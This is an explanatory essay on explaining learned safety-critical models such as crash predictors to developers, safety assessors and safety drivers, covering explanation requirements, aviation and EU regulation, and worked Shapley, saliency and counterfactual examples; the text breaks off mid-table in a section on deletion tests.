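# Judging explanations of learned safety-critical models: developers, safety assessors and human supervisors

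## What an explanation of a crash predictor is, and why accuracy alone does not settle safety

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from hand-written rules. Learned models now make or inform decisions that can injure people, in fields such as driving, intensive care and aviation. An explanation of such a model is information about why it gave an output, or how it behaves in general, in a form that a person can use. The people who ask for explanations include developers, who build, debug and retrain the model; safety assessors, who judge whether the evidence justifies putting a system into use or keeping it there; and human supervisors, who watch the system at work and can step in. These groups make different decisions, so an explanation that helps one can fail to help another.

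As an invented example, a crash predictor on board an autonomous vehicle receives three numbers several times a second: the closing speed (how fast the vehicle is gaining on the one ahead), the gap between the two, and the strength of the sun glare in the camera image. It estimates the probability of a collision within the next few seconds. Its output averages 0.10 over a reference set of scenes, which would be far too high for ordinary driving, but the developers deliberately filled the set with hazards. In one scene, the closing speed is 8 metres per second and the gap is 20 metres, so the vehicles will collide in 2.5 seconds if neither changes speed. The sun is low, and the predictor's output is 0.72, which sets off an alarm because it is over 0.50.

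What an alarm does depends on the vehicle. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan (2026), whose predictor *VAGNet* works from dashcam video, mention driver warnings, avoidance manoeuvres, a defensive driving mode and a handover to a human. In the invented vehicle, the alarm goes both to the planner, which chooses the path, and to a safety driver, who can brake or overrule it. False alarms can create new risk, and *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (2025) gives needless sudden braking as an example. A correct alarm may achieve nothing if it comes too late.

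### Predicting a crash and predicting its severity

Researchers use "crash prediction" for two different tasks. The invented model does the one that matters on board a vehicle: estimating from the current scene whether a collision is coming. *BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025) describes a real model of this kind from the dashcam company Nexar. For each moment of a video, it estimates the probability that the filming car will be in a collision within a set time. To find out how early a driver would react, ten annotators with defensive-driving certificates reviewed 726 collisions and marked when they would have acted. The median was 1.7 seconds before impact, and 90% of the marks fell between 0.7 and 3.5 seconds.

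The other job of a crash predictor is to analyse crashes that have already happened. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Traffic Crash Pattern Prediction and Safety Interventions*, trained a language model on 58,903 crash records from Washington State and Illinois to predict how many people were hurt, how badly, and in what type of crash. Every record describes a crash, so the model cannot separate crashes from safe driving, and some of its inputs, such as airbag status, are recorded after the crash. Its explanations rank alcohol-impaired driving as the leading factor in severe crashes, which is useful to a road-safety agency but not to a planner with two and a half seconds left before a crash.

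### The Oxford collision-risk model

Nahata, Omeiza and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing and Explaining Collision Risk in Dynamic Environments for Autonomous Driving Safety*, built a seconds-ahead predictor at the University of Oxford and designed its explanations along with it. Their data were 300 scenes, of about 25 seconds each, from the ride-hailing company Lyft's autonomous vehicles. For each road user near the vehicle they computed distance, speeds, accelerations, estimates of the time to collision, and fourteen "loom rates", angular speeds that help to tell a collision course from a near pass. On these they trained decision trees, which reach an output through a chain of yes-or-no tests, and random forests, which pool many trees. The forests reached an AUC of 0.98 for risk one second ahead, 0.92 for three seconds and 0.88 for five. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen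 risky case above a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5.)

The explanations are short texts of two kinds. A "why" text lists the tests that led down the tree to the output, and a "what-if" text gives conditions that would have led to a different output. In one scene, the autonomous vehicle was at a standstill with a slow vehicle nearby, and the forest's estimate of the one-second risk was 0.49. According to the what-if text, the risk would drop below 0.3 if the other vehicle were moving faster than 6.8 metres per second and one of the loom rates were positive. Nahata and colleagues set that speed to 7 metres per second, and the output fell to 0.26.

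A forest has no single path from input to output, so Nahata and colleagues pick one tree (for risk scores, the tree with the median output) and explain that. The text is exact for the chosen tree but may not hold for the whole forest, and a successful check on one scene is weak evidence that it does.

### What a good test score leaves open

With an AUC of 0.98, it is fair to ask what an explanation could add. Part of the answer is that crashes are rare. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, put US road deaths in 2023 at 1.26 per 100 million vehicle-miles. Developers therefore tend to test on collections with far more crashes than the road supplies, and scores from such collections do not carry over. Suppose the invented predictor catches 90% of crashes and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe scenes. On a test set that is half crashes, about 99% of its alarms are genuine.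 In a stream with 5,100 safe scenes for every crash, the genuine share is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01 × 5,100) ≈ 0.017,

or fewer than two alarms in a hundred. The model is the same in both cases.

The ratio of 5,100 to 1 comes from *VZCrash* (Bianconcini, Piñeiro Monteagudo and colleagues, 2026), which found 143 crashes among 735,000 harsh-driving events from a commercial fleet over 48 hours. Its models only detect crashes, using acceleration data that include the impact, which should be easier than predicting them. Even so, the best model's average precision (a summary of how well a model avoids false alarms as it catches more crashes) fell from 97.5% on the test set to about 86% on the fleet. A simple threshold on acceleration scored almost 90% on the test set and a neural network scored 97.6%, but that gap did little to indicate how much they would differ on the fleet. At a setting that caught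 108 of the fleet's crashes, the threshold raised 780 false alarms, compared with 10 for the network. The fleet figures may also overstate every model's performance, because reviewers checked only the 1,000 events that the models ranked highest and would have missed any crash that all of them ranked low.

The training objective is also a problem because it is only a stand-in for safe driving. In their survey *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021) give this mismatch as one reason explanations are needed. They add that a driving model's actions change the traffic around it, and a fixed test set cannot reproduce these changes.

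The mismatch can be wide, as it is in the Oxford model. Nahata and colleagues labelled a road user "high risk" if it would be less than 10 metres away at the chosen moment. They reasoned that vehicles further apart than that are unlikely to collide, which is sensible, but it doesn't follow that closer vehicles are likely to collide. Under this rule, a car queuing at a red light is at high risk from the car in front. The AUC of 0.98 measures how well the forest predicts whether a road user will be within 10 metres.

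Near misses, a common substitute for crashes, have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues note that many encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to collision end safely, and that researchers agree on no danger threshold except at very low values. They still want models to learn from near misses, because crashes alone provide too little data. Another problem is that some datasets include crashes that don't involve the filming car. Goldshmidt and colleagues reviewed three public collections of crash videos and found that this was true of between 40% and 92% of the crashes. On the worst of the three, two older predictors had an average precision of 0.06 out of 1 when only the filming car's own crashes counted. That score deserves little weight, because Goldshmidt and colleagues found just 13 such crashes there and their employer sells a competing model, but the labelling problem exists regardless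 of the score.

A model can also get the right answer for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. Many predictors' scores come from the Car Crash Dataset, in which most crash clips are poor-quality YouTube videos and the normal clips are high-quality recordings from another source. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan refused to test on it because they think the difference in picture quality probably explains published average precisions above 99%. *STAGNet* (2025) excludes the dataset for the same reason. A model that had learned to recognise poor-quality video would do well on this test but be useless in a car, where the same camera records both safe and dangerous moments.

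An explanation would not necessarily expose this. Karim, Li and Qin (2021), in *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents*, trained a predictor on the same dataset and reached an average precision of 94%. On average it anticipated the crash 4.57 seconds ahead, in clips that last five seconds. That average includes very low alarm thresholds, so it proves nothing on its own, but it is what one would expect if something in the first frames revealed the outcome. Karim and colleagues also produced heatmaps of the image regions that most affected the output, and judged them by how well they matched the gaze of 12 volunteers. A good match means that the heatmap highlights what people look at. It cannot rule out that the predictor relies on picture quality, which is a property of the whole frame and so has no particular location on a heatmap.

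Roy, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Driver Safety Scoring Through Inverse Crash Probability Modeling*, wanted a live safety score but trained their model on police crash records, which contain no safe driving. They made safe examples by editing crash records, shifting 80% of them to better lighting and 90% to better weather. In their explanations, poor lighting and bad weather were then the two strongest predictors. Roy and colleagues take this as agreeing with earlier research on visibility. But lighting and weather were among the features they had edited, so the model was almost certain to rely on them. An explanation can describe a model accurately and still mostly reflect how the training data was made.

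### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation covers one output, such as the 0.72, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, such as how much weight it gives glare across all scenes. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, whereas a built-in explanation comes from the model's own structure, such as the path through a single decision tree. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, uses much the same divisions. Explanations also take different forms, and one explanation can combine several. The Oxford what-if texts, for example, are both counterfactual and written. The figures in the table belong to the invented alarm.

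| Form | What it provides | For the 0.72 alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A score for each input, showing how much it contributed to the output | Average 0.10, plus 0.30 for closing speed, 0.12 for the gap and 0.20 for glare |
| Counterfactual | A small change to the input that would have changed the output | With a gap of 32 metres the output is 0.46, and there is no alarm |
| Concept-based | An account in terms that people use, instead of raw inputs such as pixels | "Vehicle ahead is braking" and "low sun" raise the output |
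| Causal | An account of how the output changes when somebody alters one factor and its effects follow through | If the vehicle ahead had not braked, closing speed and gap would both differ, and the output would be 0.15 |
| Written | A sentence or two of ordinary language | "Closing fast on the car ahead in low sun. Brake." |

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, call the form in the table "contrastive" because "counterfactual" has another meaning in the study of causation. They also point out that a model's inputs always cause its output but seldom cause the event it predicts. The 0.20 for glare therefore describes the predictor and is not evidence that glare causes crashes.

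Explanations in any of these forms can be plausible without being faithful. Plausibility is how right an explanation looks to a person, and faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model actually computed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates the two and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high, because people act on it believing that it reflects the model's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, whose fluent explanations of themselves can hide a reliance on spurious patterns.

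Written explanations of crash alarms run the same risk. The earlier predictor by Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues gave only a risk score, which does not show which object set off the alert. To fix this, *Beyond the Beep* (2026) adds heatmaps and a second model that writes a sentence about the hazard and a short command to the driver. The second model has some connection to the predictor, because its input is the video frame with the highest risk, with boxes around the regions the predictor weighted most. But it was trained to match descriptions written by human annotators, and its main test also measures agreement with them. In that test, 43.6% of its commands matched theirs word for word. For text generators that learn from human explanations, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* finds that plausibility dominates and that nothing guarantees faithfulness.

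### Three decisions about one alarm

ISO/IEC lists ten kinds of stakeholder in explanations, from data providers to regulators. Zablocki and colleagues use three broad groups, one of which includes both designers and certification bodies. At least for the 0.72 alarm, these two need separate groups, because the developer has to decide what to repair and the assessor has to decide whether to approve.

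The 0.20 for glare gives the developer something to investigate. Glare may really make crashes more likely by hiding brake lights, or the crash clips in the training data may happen to come from evenings with a low sun, much as the clips in the Car Crash Dataset came from poor cameras. The developer has days to find out which, can examine the data, and can retrain the model.

The safety assessor can conclude very little from a single alarm. To decide on approval, the assessor needs to know whether glare influences the predictor this much across the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, and whether the predictor underestimates the danger when the sky is overcast. The answers go into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If the attribution in the safety case is plausible but unfaithful, the assessor will approve or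 reject the vehicle based on something the predictor never computed.

The human supervisor has two and a half seconds to decide whether to intervene, which is too little time to read a row of decimals. A marker on the correct vehicle might help. The supervisor also does not need to know whether the weight on glare was a fault. Without any glare, the invented predictor would still have returned 0.52, enough for an alarm, and with 20 metres left at that closing speed the supervisor should brake, whatever the developer later finds.

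## Stating who needs the explanation, for which decision, and what would count as good enough

An explanation requirement is a written statement of what an explanation has to achieve for one audience. It should come before the choice of method, because a team that starts with the method will tend to ask for whatever that method produces, and the safety driver will end up with a row of decimals meant for the developer. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) proposes a single set of categories for what an application needs and what a method can supply, so that engineers can compare the two.

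### Writing the requirement

A usable requirement has seven parts:

1. Audience: the person's job, and the training that comes with it.
2. Decision: what the person might do differently because of the explanation. If nobody can name such a decision, the rest of the requirement has nothing to rest on.
3. Content: the facts about the model that bear on the decision, and whether the explanation is local or global.
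4. Timing: before the system goes into use, together with the output, or afterwards.
5. Form: a chart, a sentence, a marker on a screen, a chapter of a document.
6. Time to read: how long the person has to take the explanation in. An explanation can arrive at the right moment and still be too long.
7. Test and pass mark: a task, and a score below which the explanation fails. The team fixes the score before it sees any results.

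The time available for reading an explanation sometimes has to be calculated. In the invented alarm, the gap is 20 metres and the closing speed is 8 metres per second. Suppose the vehicle ahead holds its speed and the safety driver can brake at 6 metres per second squared. Braking to match its speed closes the gap by 8² / (2 × 6) ≈ 5.3 metres, so braking must start within (20 − 5.3) / 8 ≈ 1.8 seconds. If moving a foot to the pedal and building up brake pressure takes one second, that leaves 0.8 seconds for reading and deciding. On a wet road, with braking at 4 metres per second squared, braking must start within 1.5 seconds, which leaves only half a second, too little to read even a short sentence and decide.

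### Who asks, and what for

*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) offers a starting point for the first four parts by sorting people according to their relation to the system. Prediction-recipients, such as hospital patients, are affected by an output but do not operate the system. End users, such as car drivers, operate the system and are affected by its outputs. Expert users, such as clinicians and remote pilots, operate the system without being at risk from it, though they may be held responsible for the outcome. The other five classes are regulators, accident investigators, insurers, lawyers and courts, and service providers, meaning the companies that submit a system for approval and vouch for it. The paper leaves out developers because much of the existing research already focuses on them.

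They then distinguish six purposes:

- Clarity is understanding the model or its output at all, and the other five depend on it.
- Compliance is judging whether the system meets laws, regulations and good practice.
- Confidence is deciding how far to believe an output before acting on it.
- Consent and control covers agreeing to a recommendation, and also taking over from an autonomous vehicle that asks its driver to do so.
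- Challenge is contesting an output.
- Continual improvement is correcting and updating the system over time.

Their table connects the two lists. This shortened version merges their separate entries for explaining the data, the model and the individual output.

| Stakeholder | Occasion | Purposes | Timing | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Approving the system | Confidence, compliance | Before deployment | Global |
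| Accident investigator | Investigating an accident or incident | Clarity, compliance, continual improvement | After the incident | Local and global |
| Service provider | Deploying the system | Confidence, compliance, sometimes continual improvement | Before deployment | Global |
| End user | Using the service | Challenge, consent and control | With the decision | Local |
| Expert user | Deciding with the system's support | Confidence, consent and control, challenge | With the decision | Local and global |
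| Prediction-recipient | Being the subject of such a decision | Challenge | With the decision | Local |

The table does not make entirely clear what a safety driver needs. A safety driver sits in the vehicle and would be hurt in a crash, like an end user, but is also trained and accountable, like an expert user. This matters because only the expert user gets a global explanation. The expert's row seems the better fit, since a safety driver can learn how the predictor generally behaves before the first drive.

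McDermid and colleagues also later question their own entry for end users, asking whether explanations given at the moment of decision would help people in autonomous vehicles at all. They suggest that using a more powerful model and reserving explanations for incident investigations may be justifiable.

The scheme is based on the experience of four researchers who have worked with developers, industry and regulators. McDermid and colleagues describe the link between purposes and types of explanation as a hypothesis, and they ask for empirical studies to confirm it. The scheme is best used as a checklist to avoid overlooking anyone who needs an explanation.

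McDermid and colleagues' account also stops short of the last parts of a requirement, as their intensive-care example shows. They trained two neural networks on 1,839 hospital admissions to predict whether a patient on a ventilator would be ready to come off it within the next hour. The networks were about equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%. A chart of attributions showed that the slightly more accurate one gave noticeable weight to age and gender, while the other gave them almost none and relied more on measurements that clinicians would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. McDermid and colleagues recommend this one chart to regulators, clinicians and developers alike. It took one to two minutes to compute, which is fast enough for a regulator and probably for a clinician planning the next hour, but too slow for a safety driver. Agreement with clinical knowledge shows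 that the chart is plausible, but a test is needed to show whether any of the three audiences would decide better with it.

### How aviation separates the audiences

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than most regulators in setting out what explanations each audience should get. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, has a chapter on explainability for development and after operations, which covers engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who all want to see the inner workings in detail. Another chapter, on explainability in operation, covers people such as flight crew and air traffic controllers, who want explanations suited to their task.

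For the engineers and authorities, the applicant (the company seeking approval) should list everyone who needs an explanation and describe their role, expertise and needs. At a minimum, the explanations should clarify the link between inputs and outputs, help find leftover bias, and help show that the model has no unintended behaviour. The applicant should also document its explanation methods, build in a measure of the model's confidence, and monitor whether inputs, outputs and confidence stay within set limits. For investigators, the system must record enough to reconstruct its inputs, outputs and interactions with the crew. On an aircraft, the recording must survive a crash.

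The objectives for operation are closer to the kind of requirement set out above. For each output that matters to the task, the applicant should work out whether the user needs an explanation. Any explanation should be clear, help the user judge whether the output is appropriate, and be as detailed as suits the situation and the user's expertise. The applicant should define when the explanation appears and let the user ask for more. Training should cover what to do when the system warns that it is outside its limits, and the warning should come early enough for the user to act.

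EASA is inconsistent about whether users need explanations during emergencies. In one place, it expects users in time-critical situations to need concise explanations, but in another it says that a real-time explanation would bring no benefit in such situations and can come afterwards. Its idea of "latent" explainability offers a way to resolve this, because users who learn in training how the system works can later interpret its actions without any message. For the invented alarm, this suggests teaching the safety driver about glare beforehand and showing only a marker when the alarm occurs.

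EASA says the applicant should ensure that each explanation is valid, but it gives much less support for this objective than for the others. It proposes no way to show validity, although it gives more than a page of advice on timing. An explanation could therefore be clear, relevant and prompt but still unfaithful.

The guidance is not binding, and EASA intended it as a basis for later rules. EASA took the first step towards those rules in November 2025 with a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07. According to EASA's summary, the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the proposal's subjects and reports that a second proposal will connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), the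 second proposal was expected in 2026.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal. The same month, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular domains. A third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to systems whose human user is remote or absent, is also only a draft. EASA took comments on it until 12 August 2026.

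### Standards and the EU AI Act

Two general standards divide the audiences differently. IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, has five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. It has no group for developers because the standard makes them responsible for providing the transparency. The ISO/IEC specification's list extends back along the supply chain to data providers. For a crash predictor, IEEE 7001's main addition is the bystander, such as a pedestrian who wants to know why a vehicle braked.

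IEEE 7001 also grades transparency for each group from 0 to 5. For users, the lower levels require documentation and training material, and the higher levels require a system that can explain what it has just done or would do in a given situation. An assessor can check whether such a function exists, which is useful but is not a pass mark in the sense used here, because the function may not help anyone.

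Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must also come with instructions, which have to describe its ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) suggests that the organisation could use this information to build an explanation for the end user. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) reads the article more strictly and proposes checking that the system explains its outputs understandably with a recognised local method. Even this reading does not specify how long the user has to read the explanation or how well the explanation must work.

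These duties do not apply yet. In June 2026 the EU Council gave final approval to an amendment, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product-safety law.

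Article 13 does not apply directly to road vehicles from either date. The Act instead amends other laws, including the two main vehicle regulations, which are listed in its full title as reproduced in the law firm VdA's edition. Under those amendments, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Aviation is in the same position, which is why EASA is drafting its own specifications. Until the Commission acts, the maker of a crash predictor has to look to vehicle approval law and automotive safety standards.

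### What passengers ask

Another way to write a requirement is to ask people what they want to know. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, did this with 17 licensed drivers. Each watched six 30-second videos, two with crashes and two with near-crashes, and imagined being a passenger with no control over the vehicle. After each video, participants could type questions to the vehicle, and a researcher posing as the vehicle answered from notes about the scene.

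The participants asked more than 300 questions, which Molaei and colleagues sorted into five groups:

| What the questions were about | Share |
|---|---|
| Repairing trust after something went wrong, such as whether anyone was hurt | 23.9% |
| What the vehicle can do and how it works | 23.3% |
| Checking a guess about what had happened | 18.5% |
| Contesting the vehicle's decision | 18.5% |
| The vehicle's surroundings and condition | 15.5% |

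Many of these questions are not about any single model. A passenger cannot learn from an attribution, for example, whether the vehicle recorded the other driver's number plate. Participants also seldom explicitly asked the "what if" questions that counterfactual explanations answer.

A second study, with 83 new participants, tested whether answering people's questions helps. One group saw only the videos. A second also read a fixed text about each event, a third could put questions to a language model, and a fourth had both the text and the language model. On a quiz about the events, the median score was 57 out of 100 for the group with only the videos, 58 for the group that could ask questions but had no text, and 65 for each of the two groups that read the text. Being able to ask questions made no detectable difference to this score, with or without the text. One reason is that the quiz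 covered the events, but only 42% of the third group's questions were about them.

The result favours starting from the decision rather than from people's curiosity, but it is less striking than it looks. Molaei and colleagues took both the text and the quiz from the same expert notes, so participants who read the text had in effect seen many of the answers. The videos came from a study of ordinary cars with human drivers. Experts had written the notes about those drivers, and Molaei and colleagues reworded them as if the vehicle were speaking. Because no model was driving, the study can measure how well people absorb an account of an event, but not whether they understand a driving model.

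### Three levels of test

The last part of a requirement is the test, and a realistic test can be very expensive. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes three levels of evaluation that differ in cost and in the strength of the evidence they provide.

The most demanding evaluation uses a real task with real users, such as doctors diagnosing patients with and without the explanation. It directly measures whether the explanation helps users do the task, so it is the level to aim for when a mistake could injure someone and the developers make a claim about a particular use. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the explanation with one that a human expert would give. Tests with safety drivers have to use a simulator or a test track, since nobody can stage collisions on a public road.

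A cheaper test gives lay people a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation. This is enough to answer general questions, such as which forms of explanation people can understand under severe time pressure, and it lets a team discard bad designs before hiring safety drivers. Molaei and colleagues used a quiz of this kind, which gives little evidence about whether a trained driver would brake in time.

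The test that takes the fewest resources involves no people and instead measures a proxy for the explanation's quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim think it suits cases where earlier studies with people have already shown that this kind of explanation works, where the method is still immature, or where an experiment would be unethical. It also suits checks of faithfulness, because people's reactions to an explanation cannot show whether it is faithful to the model. Nahata and colleagues ran a small test of this kind when they changed a speed in one scene and saw the Oxford forest's output fall.

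How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on the decision it supports. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* notes that many writers accept an explanation that matches the model's decisions, even if it is not the "one true" account of them. That may be enough for a passenger, but a developer who wants to repair the model needs to know what it actually used to reach its decisions.

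### Requirements for the 0.72 alarm

The requirements below are for the invented predictor, and their numbers are invented too. A real team would have to defend its own.

| | Developer | Safety assessor | Human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Engineer who trains the predictor | Reviewer with statistical training who did not build it | Trained safety driver |
| Decision | Correct the training data and retrain, or leave glare alone | Approve, restrict or refuse driving in low sun | Brake, or leave it to the planner |
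| Content | Each input's contribution to this alarm, and glare's contribution to all alarms in the reference set | How far glare moves the output in every condition where the vehicle will drive, including overcast skies | Which road user set off the alarm |
| Timing | Within a day of the alarm | Before approval, and again after each retraining | With the alarm. Training covers glare before the first drive |
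| Form | Scores and plots in the debugging software | Chapter of the safety case, with data the assessor can rerun | Box around the vehicle on a windscreen display, with a tone |
| Time to read | Two hours | Two weeks | Half a second |
| Test | Say which of 20 retrained predictors contain a planted glare fault | Change the glare in 1,000 new scenes and compare the output with what the explanation predicts | Respond to genuine and false alarms in a simulator |
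| Pass mark | At least 18 right, and more than without the explanation | Within 0.01 in at least 95% of scenes | Brakes on within 1.5 seconds in 95% of genuine alarms, and less needless braking than with the tone alone |

The developer's test is a real task with real users. If a coin toss decides which predictors get the fault, someone guessing will get 18 or more right about twice in 10,000 attempts. The test includes a comparison without the explanation because a good engineer might find the fault from the data alone, and then the explanation would have added nothing.

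The assessor's test involves no people, because the assessor first has to know whether the explanation is faithful. The tolerance is tight because the output without glare, 0.52, is only just enough for an alarm. An explanation that was wrong by 0.05 could lead the assessor to conclude that the alarm would not have sounded. If the explanation passes, the developers still have to argue that the result supports approval, and researchers at the University of York have published a pattern for such arguments.

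The supervisor's test needs a realistic share of false alarms. If nearly every alarm in the simulator were genuine, a driver could pass easily by braking each time without looking at the display. On the road, where fewer than two alarms in a hundred might be genuine, that driver would brake hard unnecessarily dozens of times for every crash avoided.

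## Choosing an explanation method and testing whether it reports what the model did

Once a team has written its requirement, it can choose a method that supplies the required content. The main options for driving models are Shapley attribution, gradient saliency maps, counterfactual search and written reasoning traces. These methods compute different things, and a team has to know what a method computes before it can test whether the explanations are faithful.

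### Shapley attribution, worked through for the 0.72 alarm

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. When they explain a model, the inputs are the players and the output is the winnings. The method measures how much the output changes when an input becomes known, and averages that change over every order in which the inputs could become known. The score for input i is

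φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of inputs, the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the set, and v(S) is the model's output when only the inputs in S are known. The factorials give the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

A model cannot run with an input missing, so "unknown" needs a definition. Here it means that the method fills the input in with values from the reference scenes, one scene after another, and averages the outputs. For the invented predictor the results are:

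| Known inputs | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Closing speed | 0.30 |
| Gap | 0.25 |
| Glare | 0.20 |
| Closing speed and gap | 0.60 |
| Closing speed and glare | 0.42 |
| Gap and glare | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.72 |

Three inputs can become known in six orders. Each row below shows how much each input adds in one of them.

| Order | Closing speed | Gap | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, gap, glare | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
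| Speed, glare, gap | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Gap, speed, glare | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Gap, glare, speed | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Glare, speed, gap | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Glare, gap, speed | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.278 | 0.228 | 0.113 |

Apart from rounding, the averages add up to 0.62, which is the difference between 0.72 and the starting point of 0.10.

The glare score of 0.113 is the average amount by which knowing the glare raises the output for this scene. The rise is either 0.10 or 0.12 in every order, so glare adds much the same whatever else is known. The effects of closing speed and gap depend far more on each other. Alone they add 0.20 and 0.15, but together they add 0.50, and the formula splits the extra 0.15 equally between them.

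The Shapley score does not give the predictor's output without glare. Subtracting the score of 0.113 from the output of 0.72 leaves about 0.61, but the predictor returns 0.52 when the developer sets glare to zero. The two differ because the Shapley calculation treats "unknown" glare as the mix of glare in the reference scenes, some of which have a low sun. A safety assessor who used the score as the effect of removing glare would be wrong by almost 0.09, when the requirement set a tolerance of 0.01. The score also does not show whether the predictor should respond to glare, or how it responds in other scenes.

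The scores used so far for this alarm are 0.30 for closing speed, 0.12 for the gap and 0.20 for glare. Suppose they came from another attribution method that measures glare against a scene without any. Both these scores and the Shapley values add up to 0.62, but these scores put glare above the gap, while the Shapley values put it well below. A matching sum is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods designed to add up pass this check trivially.

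The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly, because the number of input sets doubles with each new input. Three inputs require 8 model outputs, and 20 inputs require more than a million. McDermid and colleagues describe the usual solution, a family of approximations called SHAP. One version works for any model, and another is a fast method for decision trees.

### Saliency maps, counterfactuals and written traces

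A saliency map is a heatmap of the parts of an image that most affect the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one pixel changes slightly. Gradients are quick to compute but describe only the effect of tiny changes. If the predictor's output levels off once glare is strong, the gradient for glare will be close to zero even though glare has already raised the output. A variant called Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline value to the current one, but somebody has to choose the baseline.

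Karim and colleagues explained their accident predictor with Grad-CAM, which works on a later stage of the network instead of on pixels. The network turns each video frame into 512 grids of 14 by 14 cells, and each grid responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM first gives every grid a weight, the average gradient of the crash score over its 196 cells:

αₖ = (1/196) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(u,v)

Here y is the crash score and Aₖ(u,v) is the value of grid k in cell (u,v). It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

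map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

Stretching the result to the size of the frame produces the heatmap. This takes about 11 milliseconds, which is fast enough for use on the road, but the heatmap is coarse because each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of the reduced frame that the network receives. Setting negative totals to zero also hides any region that lowered the crash score. The heatmap covers only the current frame, although the predictor also uses information from earlier ones.

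Counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that would have given a different output. A common objective is to find the input x′ that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ(f(x′) − t)²

where x is the actual input, d measures how far apart two inputs are, f is the model, t is the output wanted, and λ sets how much missing the target costs. For the invented alarm, a gap of 32 metres instead of 20 brings the output down to 0.46. Suppose a closing speed of 5 metres per second instead of 8 does the same. If d treats 10 metres of gap as equal to 2 metres per second, the search prefers the longer gap. If it treats 10 metres as equal to 4 metres per second, the search prefers the lower speed. McDermid and colleagues note that the choice of distance is still a research question.

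Anyone can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed input, but it can still leave out what a developer most needs to know. Removing all the glare would not cancel the alarm, so a search for the smallest change that would cancel it will tend to leave glare alone. A developer who used only counterfactuals might never find out that glare matters.

People can also choose which changes to make to the input. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Narratives to Probabilistic Reasoning*, trained a language model to infer drivers' hazardous actions from Michigan crash reports, then edited the reports to say that a driver was distracted or was a teenager. Changing a driver to a teenager markedly raised the probability the model assigned to speeding and stopping violations. This shows how the model responds to those edits, but not which small change would have altered a given output.

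Vision-language-action models take in camera images, write a reasoning trace of a sentence or more about the scene, and then produce a path for the vehicle. The trace comes first, so it could guide the path. But the model also has the images and the vehicle's recent motion, and may produce the path without using the trace. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) makes this point and calls for tests that alter the trace and check whether the path changes predictably.

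Given the requirements set out earlier, Shapley values suit the developer. The most direct way to answer the assessor's question about glare is to change the glare and rerun the predictor. A saliency map could mark the right vehicle for the safety driver if it is faithful and sharp enough.

### Removing inputs in order of importance

The most common test of an attribution method has four steps:

1. Rank the inputs by their scores.
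2. Remove the highest-ranked input, run the model and record the output.
3. Remove the next input as well, and continue until none is left.
4. Repeat with inputs in random order, and compare how quickly the outputs fall.

Researchers call this the deletion test. The insertion test runs it backwards, starting with nothing and restoring the highest-ranked inputs first. For the 0.72 alarm, with "removed" meaning "unknown", deletion gives:

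| Order of removal | After one | After two | After three |
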